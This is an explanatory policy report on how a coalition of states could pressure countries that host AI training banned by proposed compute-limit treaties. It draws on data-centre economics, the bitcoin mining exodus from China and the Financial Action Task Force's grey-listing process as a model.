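# Pressuring states that become havens for evading AI agreements

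## What is an AI haven?

Developers train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model by running a learning program over a vast body of text, images and code, on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, until the model can hold a conversation or write software. The computing power this takes, called compute, is the part of the work that governments can most easily see and count. Researchers and campaign groups have therefore proposed international agreements under which states would forbid training runs above a certain size, or allow them only under inspection. A developer could evade such an agreement by training the model in a country whose government has not signed it, or has signed but does not enforce it.

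An AI haven is a state that hosts, and does not stop, AI training or computing that an international agreement prohibits or requires states to monitor. A state with no AI rules is not a haven if it has no large data centre, because it has no such activity to stop. A non-party (a state that has not joined the agreement and so has no legal duty under it) is not necessarily a haven either, because its domestic law may be just as strict. The chips must be in the state, but the developer's head office and customers can be anywhere.

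The definition of a haven also depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had made since 2023 and found that most would limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a limit of 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. The highest limit is ten thousand times the lowest. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for recent AI hardware, would reach 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days, and reaching 10^25 in the same time would take ten thousand such chips. A university server room could therefore put its government in breach of the strictest proposal, but only a state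 with a large data centre could be a haven under the loosest.

The compute limit would also change over time, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Miotti and Wasil therefore propose that the parties meet at least once a year to review it. If the parties lowered the limit, a data centre that was lawful one year could make its host state a haven the next, even if it had added no chips.

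### Three kinds of host

States could become havens in three ways, each of which calls for a different response from the coalition, the group of states that have joined the agreement and enforce it together. The examples below are imaginary.

One kind of haven is a country that has not joined the agreement and permits the activity it restricts. For example, a country with cheap gas might decline to sign, lease a site to a foreign developer, and let the developer train a model there well above the limit. This would not break international law, since a treaty binds only its parties. The coalition cannot appeal to a promise, so it has to change what the government stands to gain or lose. Some countries stay outside agreements for reasons other than attracting business. The United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that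 seven countries were party to all of them and 118, most of them in the global South, were party to none. A government that had no seat at the negotiation has a different complaint from one that stayed away to attract data centres, and would probably need a different offer.

A party may also lack the capacity to stop the activity. A small state might ratify the agreement and copy the limit into its own law, but have only three officials to enforce it, none of whom can tell whether a rented hall of chips is training a new model or answering queries with an old one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. However, assessing models is harder than counting chips. A customs office and an electricity company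 can learn a lot about a data centre without understanding what runs in it, so the lack of expertise may matter less for enforcing a compute limit than for enforcing rules about what a model can do.

The last case is a party that chooses not to enforce the agreement. For example, a state may have trained inspectors and a full register of data centres, but the responsible ministry never sends anyone to the one that the national investment fund half owns. This is a breach, but it is hard to prove because a state that prefers not to inspect can look exactly like one that cannot. Offering help is a rough test: a government short of staff has every reason to accept foreign trainers and equipment, while one protecting an operator has reason to stall. But an honest government might also refuse foreign inspectors on grounds of national security.

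### Why the place matters

A developer can train a model far from its users, because training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, that the developer can copy over a network and run in other countries. The developer also does not need to build anything in the haven. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on how states could check one another's claims about advanced AI, points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction and so avoid checks that rely on the location of chips or on tracing their shipment.

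Data and algorithms copy easily, but AI hardware is much harder to move. The chips sit in large buildings and draw a great deal of power. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute that developers use to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. This growth makes the largest sites harder to hide. Cloud services also depend on physical sites, as an opinion article in The Jakarta Post illustrates with the example of Iranian drones that targeted three Amazon Web Services facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and hit two of them directly. The government in charge where a site is located can send inspectors or cut the electricity.

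Few places could currently serve as AI havens. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%, according to the United Nations panel. If both the United States and China joined an agreement and enforced it, a developer looking for a haven would have to use the remaining 10% or build new capacity with chips from a supply chain in which single firms hold 80% or more of the market at several steps. If either country stayed out, it would be the largest potential haven, and tools designed to pressure small states would probably be rather weak against it. These figures cover only known clusters, which is a real limitation because a developer evading a treaty would want an unknown one.

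The coalition has limited time to act, because a haven only has to host a training run until it ends. Once the developer has copied the weights abroad, inspectors who arrive at the data centre can seize chips but cannot undo the training. If the developer publishes the weights, no one can recall them, which the panel notes is true of open models generally. Pressure that takes two or three years to change a host's law may therefore prevent later runs, but it does nothing about the one already under way.

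### What states have agreed so far

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement appears to limit AI training. When Scholefield and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, treaties with compute limits existed only as proposals from researchers and campaigners, and many of the initiatives that governments had launched relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

One is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the size of training runs. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) that the convention was not yet in force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and only the European Union had deposited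 one. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified it.

The other is the dialogue on "super intelligence" between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries had agreed to hold it. On 10 November, a week before the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to bring an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for each government to alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nothing he described would cap training in either country.

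The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum on AI, but neither makes rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is mandated to inform policy without prescribing it, and the General Assembly has limited it to non-military AI. The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was scheduled to hold its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and its second in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part in the first session at working level and that its delegate emphasised adoption and economic growth.

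No agreement yet prohibits any AI training, so AI havens in the treaty sense are still hypothetical. The nearest cases today involve export controls and differences between national laws. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, but a buyer who cannot import them may rent them in a third country. A government that allows this is frustrating American law rather than breaking an agreement of its own. National laws also vary. Roughly 90 countries have a national AI strategy and at least 33 have passed binding legislation, according to an article in The Jakarta Post. The EU's AI Act carries fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, while the US government's AI Action Plan treats deregulation as a competitive advantage. The article also reports that companies with high-risk systems are already looking for the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, though it names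 no company. EU duties apply to any model that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company trained it, which limits what a developer gains by moving.

Much of this diplomacy reflects fear of a "race to the bottom", in which governments or companies cut safeguards because their rivals do. The EU's representative raised it at the Geneva dialogue, and the United Nations panel raises it in its chapter on security. The panel writes that the pace of AI development already exceeds the capacity to manage its risks, and that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could avoid a race to the bottom arising from "pure competition between corporations and countries". The Jakarta Post article stretches this into a warning about jurisdictions competing to offer the most permissive rules. A race of that kind would produce havens, but the panel's sentence covers rivalry in general, including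 rivalry between the two leading AI powers. The panel also offers its claim as a judgement, without a measured case of developers moving to escape a safety rule, so the claim supports the case for common standards but is not evidence that havens are forming.

### Four ways to press a host

If an agreement did come into force, the coalition would have four main tools for dealing with a haven.

In peer review, experts from other states examine the host's laws and practice and report what they find. The coalition can then act on findings rather than suspicion, and a willing but poorly equipped government learns what it needs to fix.

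Listing means publicly naming a state as failing the standard. Banks, investors and suppliers may then avoid that state without anyone ordering them to. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes the best-known lists. In October 2026, Monaco was working to get off the FATF's "grey list" (UA.News, *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol*, 2026).

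Denial of inputs means withholding what prohibited training needs, above all advanced chips. It works only while the coalition controls the supply.

Market-access penalties are government restrictions on trade, services or investment with the host. They can hit parts of its economy unrelated to AI, which makes them forceful but also harder to justify.

All four measures act on governments. Refusing a chip licence directly affects a company, but the host state can get the refusal lifted by changing its law or starting to enforce it. Prosecution instead targets the developer who ran the training or the manager who rented out the chips, and it requires evidence, a suspect and a court with jurisdiction. When the activity takes place in a non-party that permits it, the evidence and the suspect are there too, and many extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. Even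 a conviction removes only one operator, and the next can use the same site and power supply under the same permissive law.

The coalition's members could still prosecute their own firms and nationals for training models abroad if their laws covered it, and the threat might deter many developers. A developer with no owners, staff or assets in the coalition has much less to fear from its courts. Unless the coalition resorts to sabotage or force, only the host government can stop that developer.

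## Why would a state host prohibited AI computing?

Whether a government stops prohibited training will depend partly on how much money it makes from the data centre. The operator buys electricity, leases land, pays taxes and perhaps a licence fee, and hires people to build and run the site. But a lawful data centre brings in the same kinds of money, so a government has a financial reason to host prohibited work only if that work pays better or lawful customers will not come.

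Hosting may also bring diplomatic influence. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that countries which host compute can tax it, control access to it and regulate its use. They compare a bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and think that even a single-digit percentage share would give leverage if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. They concede that hosting a foreign-operated data centre does not give a country control of the models trained there, and that the chips still come from abroad. A haven with one site would earn rent but have much less leverage than such a bloc.

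The host has to weigh the benefits against the strain on its power and water. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI clusters in four countries and puts the water use of a cluster of only 1,024 chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at 34.3 million litres a year. The UAE scores 4.82 out of 5 for water stress. At the same rate, 40,000 chips would use about 1.3 billion litres a year, although other chips and cooling systems could change that figure a lot. The host could also lose money by subsidising power. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so selling it power at three cents per kilowatt-hour below cost would lose the state about $26 million a year.

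A data centre can also become a target, which the host state then has to defend. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft of model weights, sabotage and covert access among the risks. It also reports Iranian state media's claim that Iran struck the Amazon site in Bahrain in March because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf, which the operator pays for, then rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

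### The World Bank's trade model

A would-be haven may not be able to rely on cheap electricity alone, though it seems the obvious thing to sell. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper published in July, mostly concludes that energy-rich developing countries cannot turn cheap electricity into exports of compute.

In Lokshin's Ricardian model, countries trade because their relative production costs differ. The product is computation, and he calls selling it across borders "FLOP exporting". A country's cost per unit depends on its electricity, hardware and data centre buildings. Each country's output is also limited, which Lokshin estimates from its data centres and electricity supply, so the cheapest producer cannot serve the whole world.

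The model then adds the cost of delivery. Distance adds almost nothing for training, but answering users' queries, known as inference, loses value with delay, and Lokshin treats that loss as an "iceberg" cost, as if part of a cargo melted on the way. He also adds a "sovereignty premium", which raises the delivered price when the buyer's country distrusts the seller's. (This premium is a handicap for the seller, unlike the evasion premium discussed below.)

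Lokshin calibrates the model for 85 countries. According to his *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), the inputs include electricity prices, temperatures, construction costs, network delays and the World Bank's governance indicators. He corrects for energy subsidies because subsidised prices make a country look like a cheaper producer than it is.

The cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 percent across the 85 countries, because hardware makes up roughly 90 percent of that cost and sells at much the same price everywhere. If a unit of compute costs $100 and $90 of that pays for hardware, a country that halves all the other costs saves its customer $5.

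Other frictions can easily cancel a saving of that size. Lokshin finds that when developing-country operators borrow locally, a cost of capital 10 percentage points above that of large cloud companies from the US and other rich countries adds about $0.29 to each chip-hour. That is roughly four times the whole spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Once he includes the sovereignty premium, distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, eliminates nearly all of the developing countries' export potential. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer in the model, has 5 MW of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies but rank in the middle on cost.

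Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility, by which he means data rules that courts enforce, stable regulation, power contracts that buyers can rely on, access to finance, and political alignment with buyers.

A World Bank team checked that his code reproduces his results, but this does not test his assumptions. Several inputs are his own estimates, including each country's data centre capacity and a reliability index based partly on grid scores he assigned. A country's exact rank therefore deserves little weight. The narrow spread in costs is more reliable, because it follows mainly from the price of hardware, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues find something similar with a different kind of model. They estimate the value of a 100 MW data centre over its life in ten countries. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American site $441 million, or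 about 4 percent of its roughly $10 billion value. Opening a year late would cost $543 million.

A gas-rich state with spare generating capacity could attract developers by connecting them to power quickly, though its low electricity prices would matter little to them. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power ready for chips would find demand "whatever the power costs".

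### The evasion premium

A haven can sell permission to run computations that lawful hosts must refuse. Customers barred elsewhere would pay extra for that permission. This evasion premium is the haven's price minus the price of equivalent lawful compute. If lawful compute costs $10 per chip-hour and a barred developer pays the haven $13, the premium is $3, or 30 percent.

Nobody seems to have measured how much extra customers would pay for AI computing that evades an agreement, and with no binding limit on training there is little to measure yet. Even a small premium could matter more than geography. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a 5 percent rise in a data centre's steady revenue would increase its life-cycle value by about 8.5 percent. In their peacetime estimates, the UAE's advantage over the United States as a location is only 3.5 percent. A haven that could keep its prices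 5 percent above the lawful market would offer investors a larger advantage than the best location in the study, provided that its chips cost no more and it kept its customers.

A host's profits are uncertain, because a barred customer may leave after a few months of training and an operator who cannot buy chips openly will pay more for them. The premium a host can charge also rises as the coalition closes other havens. Ten permissive hosts would undercut one another, but if nine were closed, the last could charge much more.

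Credibility would still matter to these customers, though in a different way from the one Lokshin models. A developer shut out of OECD data centres cares whether the power stays on, not whether OECD buyers trust the host. It also cares whether the government might seize the chips or copy the weights, because it could hardly ask a court in the coalition for help. And a government willing to sell permission may withdraw it under pressure halfway through a run. So the most profitable haven would probably be a well-run state outside the agreement, and the coalition could reduce the host's premium just by making customers doubt that the host will resist pressure.

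### What a 100 MW site would leave in the country

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW by December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That suggests a 100 MW site could run just under 50,000 chips, though the revenue assumptions in their model imply closer to 40,000.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres, estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, a 100 MW data centre would cost $4.4 billion, including $3 billion for hardware. Lokshin mentions a project of similar size in Armenia, with 50,000 chips as part of a $4 billion investment.

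Revenue is much less certain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate nearly $200 million a month for a 100 MW site when it first reaches full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year, based on what customers pay to rent chips on demand. Large customers on long contracts pay far less. The data centre company IREN expects about $1.94 billion a year from a five-year contract to supply Microsoft with 200 MW, or about $970 million per 100 MW.

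The table shows where the money goes at both prices. It uses an electricity price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, writes off the hardware over four years and the rest of the site over fifteen, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues do, and applies the 15 percent corporation tax that Trinidad and Tobago's trade ministry (2026) advertises for its special economic zones. The wage bill is an assumption: 200 staff at $50,000 each. GDP is rounded to $27 billion for Trinidad and Tobago and $540 billion for the UAE.

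| Millions of dollars a year | Long-contract price | On-demand price |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 970 | 2,400 |
| Electricity | 66 | 66 |
| Write-off of hardware and buildings | 843 | 843 |
| Local wages | 10 | 10 |
| Profit before tax | 51 | 1,481 |
| Tax at 15 percent | 8 | 222 |
| Electricity, wages and tax paid in the host country | 84 | 298 |
| Share of Trinidad and Tobago's GDP | 0.3% | 1.1% |
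| Share of the UAE's GDP | 0.02% | 0.06% |

Between 9 and 12 percent of revenue stays in the country. Most of the rest pays for imported chips or goes to the owners. This estimate overstates the host's share because it leaves out interest and maintenance, which would reduce the taxable profit, and counts the whole electricity bill as income even though the power company has to buy fuel. Trinidad and Tobago's trade ministry also advertises tax holidays, which could eliminate the tax for some years. Land rent and construction work would add some income. A foreign-owned site could raise measured GDP by much more than these amounts, because GDP includes profits that leave the country.

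If barred customers paid an evasion premium of 50 percent over the long-contract price, revenue would rise by $485 million. A government that took half of the increase as a licence fee would gain about $240 million a year, nearly three times what it would get from the lawful site. That is 0.9 percent of Trinidad and Tobago's GDP but only 0.04 percent of the UAE's. The 50 percent figure is invented, so the example shows only how strongly the host's income depends on the premium and on its bargain with the operator.

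### The countries building now

The countries now trying to attract lawful data centres show what governments hope to gain from hosting. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* compares their competition to how small states once used low taxes to draw in banks.

Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people, signed memorandums with two American companies in July 2026. Developing Telecoms reports that the accountancy firm EY is to develop a 300 MW data centre with partners, and that Hummingbird AI would build a 150 MW one that could later grow to 500 MW. Hummingbird hopes to start operating in early 2028. The government will put both projects through due diligence before deciding on either.

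The country offers developers natural gas, which generates nearly all its electricity, and several undersea cables. The announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs, GZERO Media reports, but critics asked what the country would get in return for the power and water. Fortune (2026) also reported environmental concerns. A government in this position could be tempted by an evasion premium, since one site might add nearly 1 percent to national income. Besides a willingness to host prohibited computing, it would also have little to offer a developer that other gas producers could not match.

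Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all invested in data centres in Malaysia. Some of the country's data centres train models, and others serve Singapore, where land and power are scarce and expensive. Demand from Singapore explains part of Malaysia's success, which fits Lokshin's finding that the country attracts investment despite middling costs. Malaysia has more to lose than a newcomer to the industry, because sheltering one prohibited training run would put its business with those three companies at risk.

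The Gulf states have more money and larger plans. Latitude Media lists the five-gigawatt Stargate UAE project, a $10 billion partnership between Google and the Saudi company HUMAIN, Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment to the UAE and a 500 MW data centre that xAI announced for Saudi Arabia. All were still under construction in the spring of 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a UAE site takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, the shortest of the ten countries they compare, compared with 42 months in Germany. In their scenario where the war with Iran is prolonged, the UAE falls to sixth place.

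Taxes and power sales from a single site are trivial to an economy the size of the UAE's, but Gulf sovereign wealth funds can also take stakes in the infrastructure and earn profits as well as rent. The diplomatic return may be worth more. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging exchange in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and supplies the technology Gulf states need to diversify their economies. A Gulf government would therefore hardly respond to a threat to one data centre's revenue, but it might respond to a threat to this exchange, including the chip licences it depends on.

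### What happened when bitcoin miners left China

Bitcoin mining offers some evidence of how quickly computing moves after a ban. Miners run specialised machines that compete for new coins by adding records to the bitcoin ledger. In May and June 2021, when China had a little under half of the world's mining power, Chinese authorities ordered miners to shut down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share had fallen to zero by July. It put the United States' share at about 35 percent and Kazakhstan's at about 18 percent by the end of August. World mining power roughly halved and then recovered by the end of the year.

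The centre's later estimates put China back at about a fifth of the total in early 2022. Some miners had evidently gone underground instead of abroad. The earlier figure of zero was probably never accurate, since the centre locates miners by their internet addresses, which they can disguise. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because the computing that governments can see may fall by more than the total.

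Kazakhstan's welcome to cryptocurrency miners did not last. Its grid ran short of electricity the following winter, and the authorities cut off the miners' supply, taxed the power they used and later required them to hold licences. Domestic shortages led to these measures without a foreign campaign, so a coalition might find allies among a haven's own electricity consumers.

An AI data centre would be harder to drive out in this way. At the long-contract price, the 100 MW site earns about $1.10 for each kilowatt-hour it uses and pays 7.5 cents for the power. Its host could triple the electricity tariff, use the extra revenue to compensate households and still keep the customer. Bitcoin miners could absorb a much smaller increase because electricity is their main running cost.

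AI data centres also take longer to move than mining operations. A miner can put machines in a shipping container, plug them in at a new site and tolerate interruptions. The largest training clusters need liquid cooling, fast links between thousands of chips and a steady supply of power. Even at Abilene, OpenAI took 13 months to bring the first 147 MW into operation, and the American company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land. The coalition would probably have at least a year's warning of a purpose-built haven. It would have much less if a developer rented chips already running in a non-party, or moved chips there in smaller numbers. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle.

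## How does the Financial Action Task Force list a country?

The G7 group of large economies founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, with 16 members, to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits through banks. It is not based on a treaty. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) put its staff at 65. In 1990 the task force published 40 recommendations on matters such as which acts states should treat as crimes and what banks should find out about their customers. It later extended them to terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The recommendations are not legally binding, even on members.

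The FATF (2025) has 40 members. It reaches most other states through nine regional bodies, whose members undertake to apply the same recommendations and to let outside experts assess them. The network covers more than 200 countries and territories, so most of them follow standards they have no vote on. Only the plenary, the meeting of the FATF's own members, can put a country on a list or take it off, and it decides by consensus. It meets every February, June and October.

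### The list of 2000

At first the FATF had no means of pressing states outside its membership. In June 2000 it began listing them as "Non-Cooperative Countries or Territories", naming 15 at first and eight more the following year. FATF members wrote the criteria, ran the reviews and published the names, whether or not the governments concerned had agreed. The list included both offshore centres, such as the Bahamas and Liechtenstein, and countries that were not offshore centres, according to the encyclopaedia article *Financial Action Task Force blacklist*.

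Many of the states under review were members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Both institutions disliked a process in which one group of countries judged others by criteria it had not applied to itself. In 2002 they agreed to a trial in which they would help assess countries against the FATF's recommendations, on condition that the FATF started no new round of naming countries during the trial. The FATF accepted, and it removed the countries already on the list as they changed their laws. Myanmar was the last to come off, in October 2006.

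The current process dates from 2007, according to the FATF's *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, and the FATF strengthened it in 2009. It normally starts with an evaluation, which FATF members also undergo. In October 2026, for example, the plenary adopted reports on the United States and Mexico. Before putting a country on the grey list, the FATF also asks its government to commit to reform. This commitment is not entirely voluntary, because a government that refuses can expect a harsher public statement instead.

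### How a country gets on the grey list

The process usually starts with a mutual evaluation, the FATF's version of peer review, in which experts visit the country and rate it in two ways. For technical compliance, they check whether the necessary laws and institutions exist, and rate the country on each of the FATF's 40 recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they assess whether the system works, and rate 11 "immediate outcomes" as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country with an excellent law against money laundering could still be rated low on effectiveness if its courts had never convicted anyone under it.

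The current round of evaluations began in 2024 and should reach each country about every six years, under procedures that the FATF adopted in 2022 and last amended in June 2026. Countries with poor results go to a committee called the International Co-operation Review Group. In the October 2024 edition of the procedures, the FATF (2024) refers a country if it meets any one of four criteria:

- It has 15 or more ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant.
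- It has such a rating on three or more of six core recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, checks on customers, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
- Nine or more of its 11 outcomes are moderate or low, with at least two of them low.
- Six or more of its 11 outcomes are low.

In the previous round the first threshold was 20 poor ratings. The last two criteria depend entirely on results, so a government cannot avoid referral just by passing laws.

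The FATF actively reviews a referred country only if its financial system is large enough to matter abroad. It gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits) exceeds $10 billion. In the previous round, the usual threshold was $5 billion in financial assets. The FATF (2024) also made it easier for the least developed countries to avoid review. Countries below the threshold stay in a pool, and the FATF can select one for review at any time.

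A country under active review then gets an observation period, generally a year, to work through the evaluators' most important recommendations. If it carries out all or nearly all of them, it leaves the process without being listed. Some countries seem to avoid listing this way. *"Black and grey" lists*, by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, reports that the FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories by October 2024 and had publicly named 112 of them. Some of the other 25 may still have been under observation.

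If too much remains undone, a regional panel of reviewers, called a Joint Group, draws up an action plan with deadlines, in consultation with the government. The FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to the plan. The country goes on the grey list once the government has made that commitment and the plenary has adopted the plan.

A country can also be nominated, which is a faster route to listing. Any delegation to the FATF or a regional body can nominate a country if it has direct and specific knowledge of a problem, such as a serious laundering risk, a major gap in the law or a persistent failure to co-operate with other states. If the plenary accepts the nomination, the country gets no observation period. The FATF can also review a state that does not allow its evaluation to be published on time, or one that belongs to neither the FATF nor a regional body, so staying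 outside the network does not protect a state from listing.

### Removal and escalation

A grey-listed country reports regularly to its Joint Group. When the country has completed its action plan, a team of at least five people visits, normally for two days, and meets officials, a minister and private firms. The team checks that the reforms are in use and that the government intends to keep them. If the team's findings are positive, the plenary takes the country off the list.

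If a government refuses to commit to a plan, or makes too little progress after about a year, the FATF can ask member states to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, which means stricter checks such as asking a customer to prove where money came from. If that fails, the FATF may call for countermeasures, which restrict financial business with the country.

Once a Joint Group has agreed on how much progress a country has made, the plenary can change the group's proposal only by consensus, so a single member cannot overturn it. But the statement asking for stricter checks also requires a consensus, so one member could in principle block it to protect a friendly government.

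The FATF can be patient with countries that miss their deadlines. According to its June statement, *grey list* (2026), Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023. Every deadline in both countries' plans had passed by the time of the statement, and the FATF encouraged them to continue.

The four countries that the FATF listed in the first half of 2026 (Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq) joined the list 17 to 20 months after the adoption of their evaluation reports. The FATF does not appear to publish an average time on the list, but the four countries it removed in October 2026 had spent an average of 34 months there (24 for Côte d'Ivoire, 28 for Monaco, 36 for Bulgaria and 48 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo). This is a rough estimate of the typical stay, and probably too low, because it leaves out countries such as Haiti that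 are still on the list.

A country could therefore take four years or more to go from a bad evaluation to removal from the list, which is far too slow to stop a training run already under way. The nomination route would better suit a coalition facing an AI haven, because it lets members act on specific evidence without waiting for the next evaluation.

### Monaco from evaluation to removal

Monaco has fewer than 40,000 residents and a large wealth management industry. MONEYVAL, its regional body within the Council of Europe, placed it under enhanced follow-up in January 2023, according to WebTimeMedias' *Monaco sort de la liste grise du GAFI* (2026). The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024, the month Monaco made its political commitment, even though the government and parliament had already begun changing the law. In all, they passed nine laws that created, amended or repealed 748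 provisions.

By December 2024, MONEYVAL had found that Monaco complied with 39 of the 40 recommendations, as Monaco Tribune's *FATF* (2025) reported. Monaco still stayed on the list for another 22 months because its action plan mostly called for results. The FATF wanted it to ask other countries more often to find and seize criminal assets, seize more suspicious property itself, impose tougher penalties, and give its investigators and courts more resources.

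A joint meeting of the FATF and MONEYVAL reviewed the plan in June 2025 and found that Monaco had largely addressed every action due by then. In June 2026 the FATF judged the whole plan substantially complete and ordered an on-site visit, which took place in September. The plenary removed Monaco from the list on 30 October 2026, 45 months after MONEYVAL put it under enhanced follow-up.

The reforms had some measurable effects. Bruno Dalles, the head of Monaco's financial security authority, says the staff of its financial intelligence unit grew from 20 to 80. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Monaco fined about fifteen companies nearly €10 million, including €6 million for the Swiss bank UBS. The authorities also count 28 money-laundering convictions in 2025, up from three in 2021, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*. These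 figures show that Monaco is enforcing its law more often. They are weaker evidence that less dirty money passes through the country, since convictions can rise while laundering stays the same.

### The lists after October 2026

The October plenary added no countries to either list. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries in June, and the plenary removed four, which left 18 on the grey list. Three countries remained on the black list.

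| List | Countries and territories | What the FATF asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the FATF's findings into account when assessing risk |
| Black | Myanmar | Apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
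| Black | Iran, North Korea | Apply countermeasures as well |

The FATF states that it does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, and it warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. It would therefore let a bank in Paris treat a Kenyan coffee exporter with a long, clean record much as the bank did before Kenya's listing. The FATF calls for much stricter measures against black-listed countries. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, lists the countermeasures against North Korea: other states should end their banks' correspondent relationships with North Korean banks (the accounts through which banks make payments for one another), close those banks' branches and subsidiaries, and limit business with North Korean persons.

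National and regional laws can give the grey list more force than the FATF intends. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) noted that the European Union and the United Kingdom used both FATF lists to draw up their own lists of high-risk countries. The consequences may also continue after a country leaves the grey list. Brodie (2026) reported in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* that Monaco was still on the EU's list after the October plenary. The European Commission must decide separately whether to remove it.

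The FATF warned two countries in October. It will consider countermeasures against Myanmar, which it criticised for online fraud and scams, if it sees no further progress by February 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). It also expressed "significant concern" at the pace of reform in Vietnam, which joined the grey list in June 2023, and said it would consider unspecified "next steps" if Vietnam did not make tangible improvements by the same deadline. Under FATF procedures, the next step for a grey-listed country that makes too little progress is a call for enhanced due diligence.

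## Does FATF listing change national laws?

A government on the FATF's grey list might pass every law the FATF asks for even if the listing costs its economy nothing and launderers carry on as before. Researchers have therefore studied these effects separately. There is strong evidence that listed countries change their laws, but researchers disagree about whether listing costs those countries money, and there is little evidence on whether less dirty money moves through them afterwards.

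### Listed countries pass the laws

Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said in a talk about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* that fewer than ten countries had a law making it a crime to finance terrorism in 2001. About 20 had a strong law in 2009, the year before the FATF began its current lists, and more than 100 did about six years later.

Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted these laws. In 2009, none of the countries that the FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed. After 60 months, an unlisted country had about a 25 percent chance of having a strong law, while almost every listed country had one. Morse describes listed countries as eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. This presumably refers to the speed of adoption, since 100 percent is only four times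 25 percent. If 75 percent of unlisted countries lack the law after five years, about 10 percent (0.75^8) of a group adopting at eight times the rate would still lack it.

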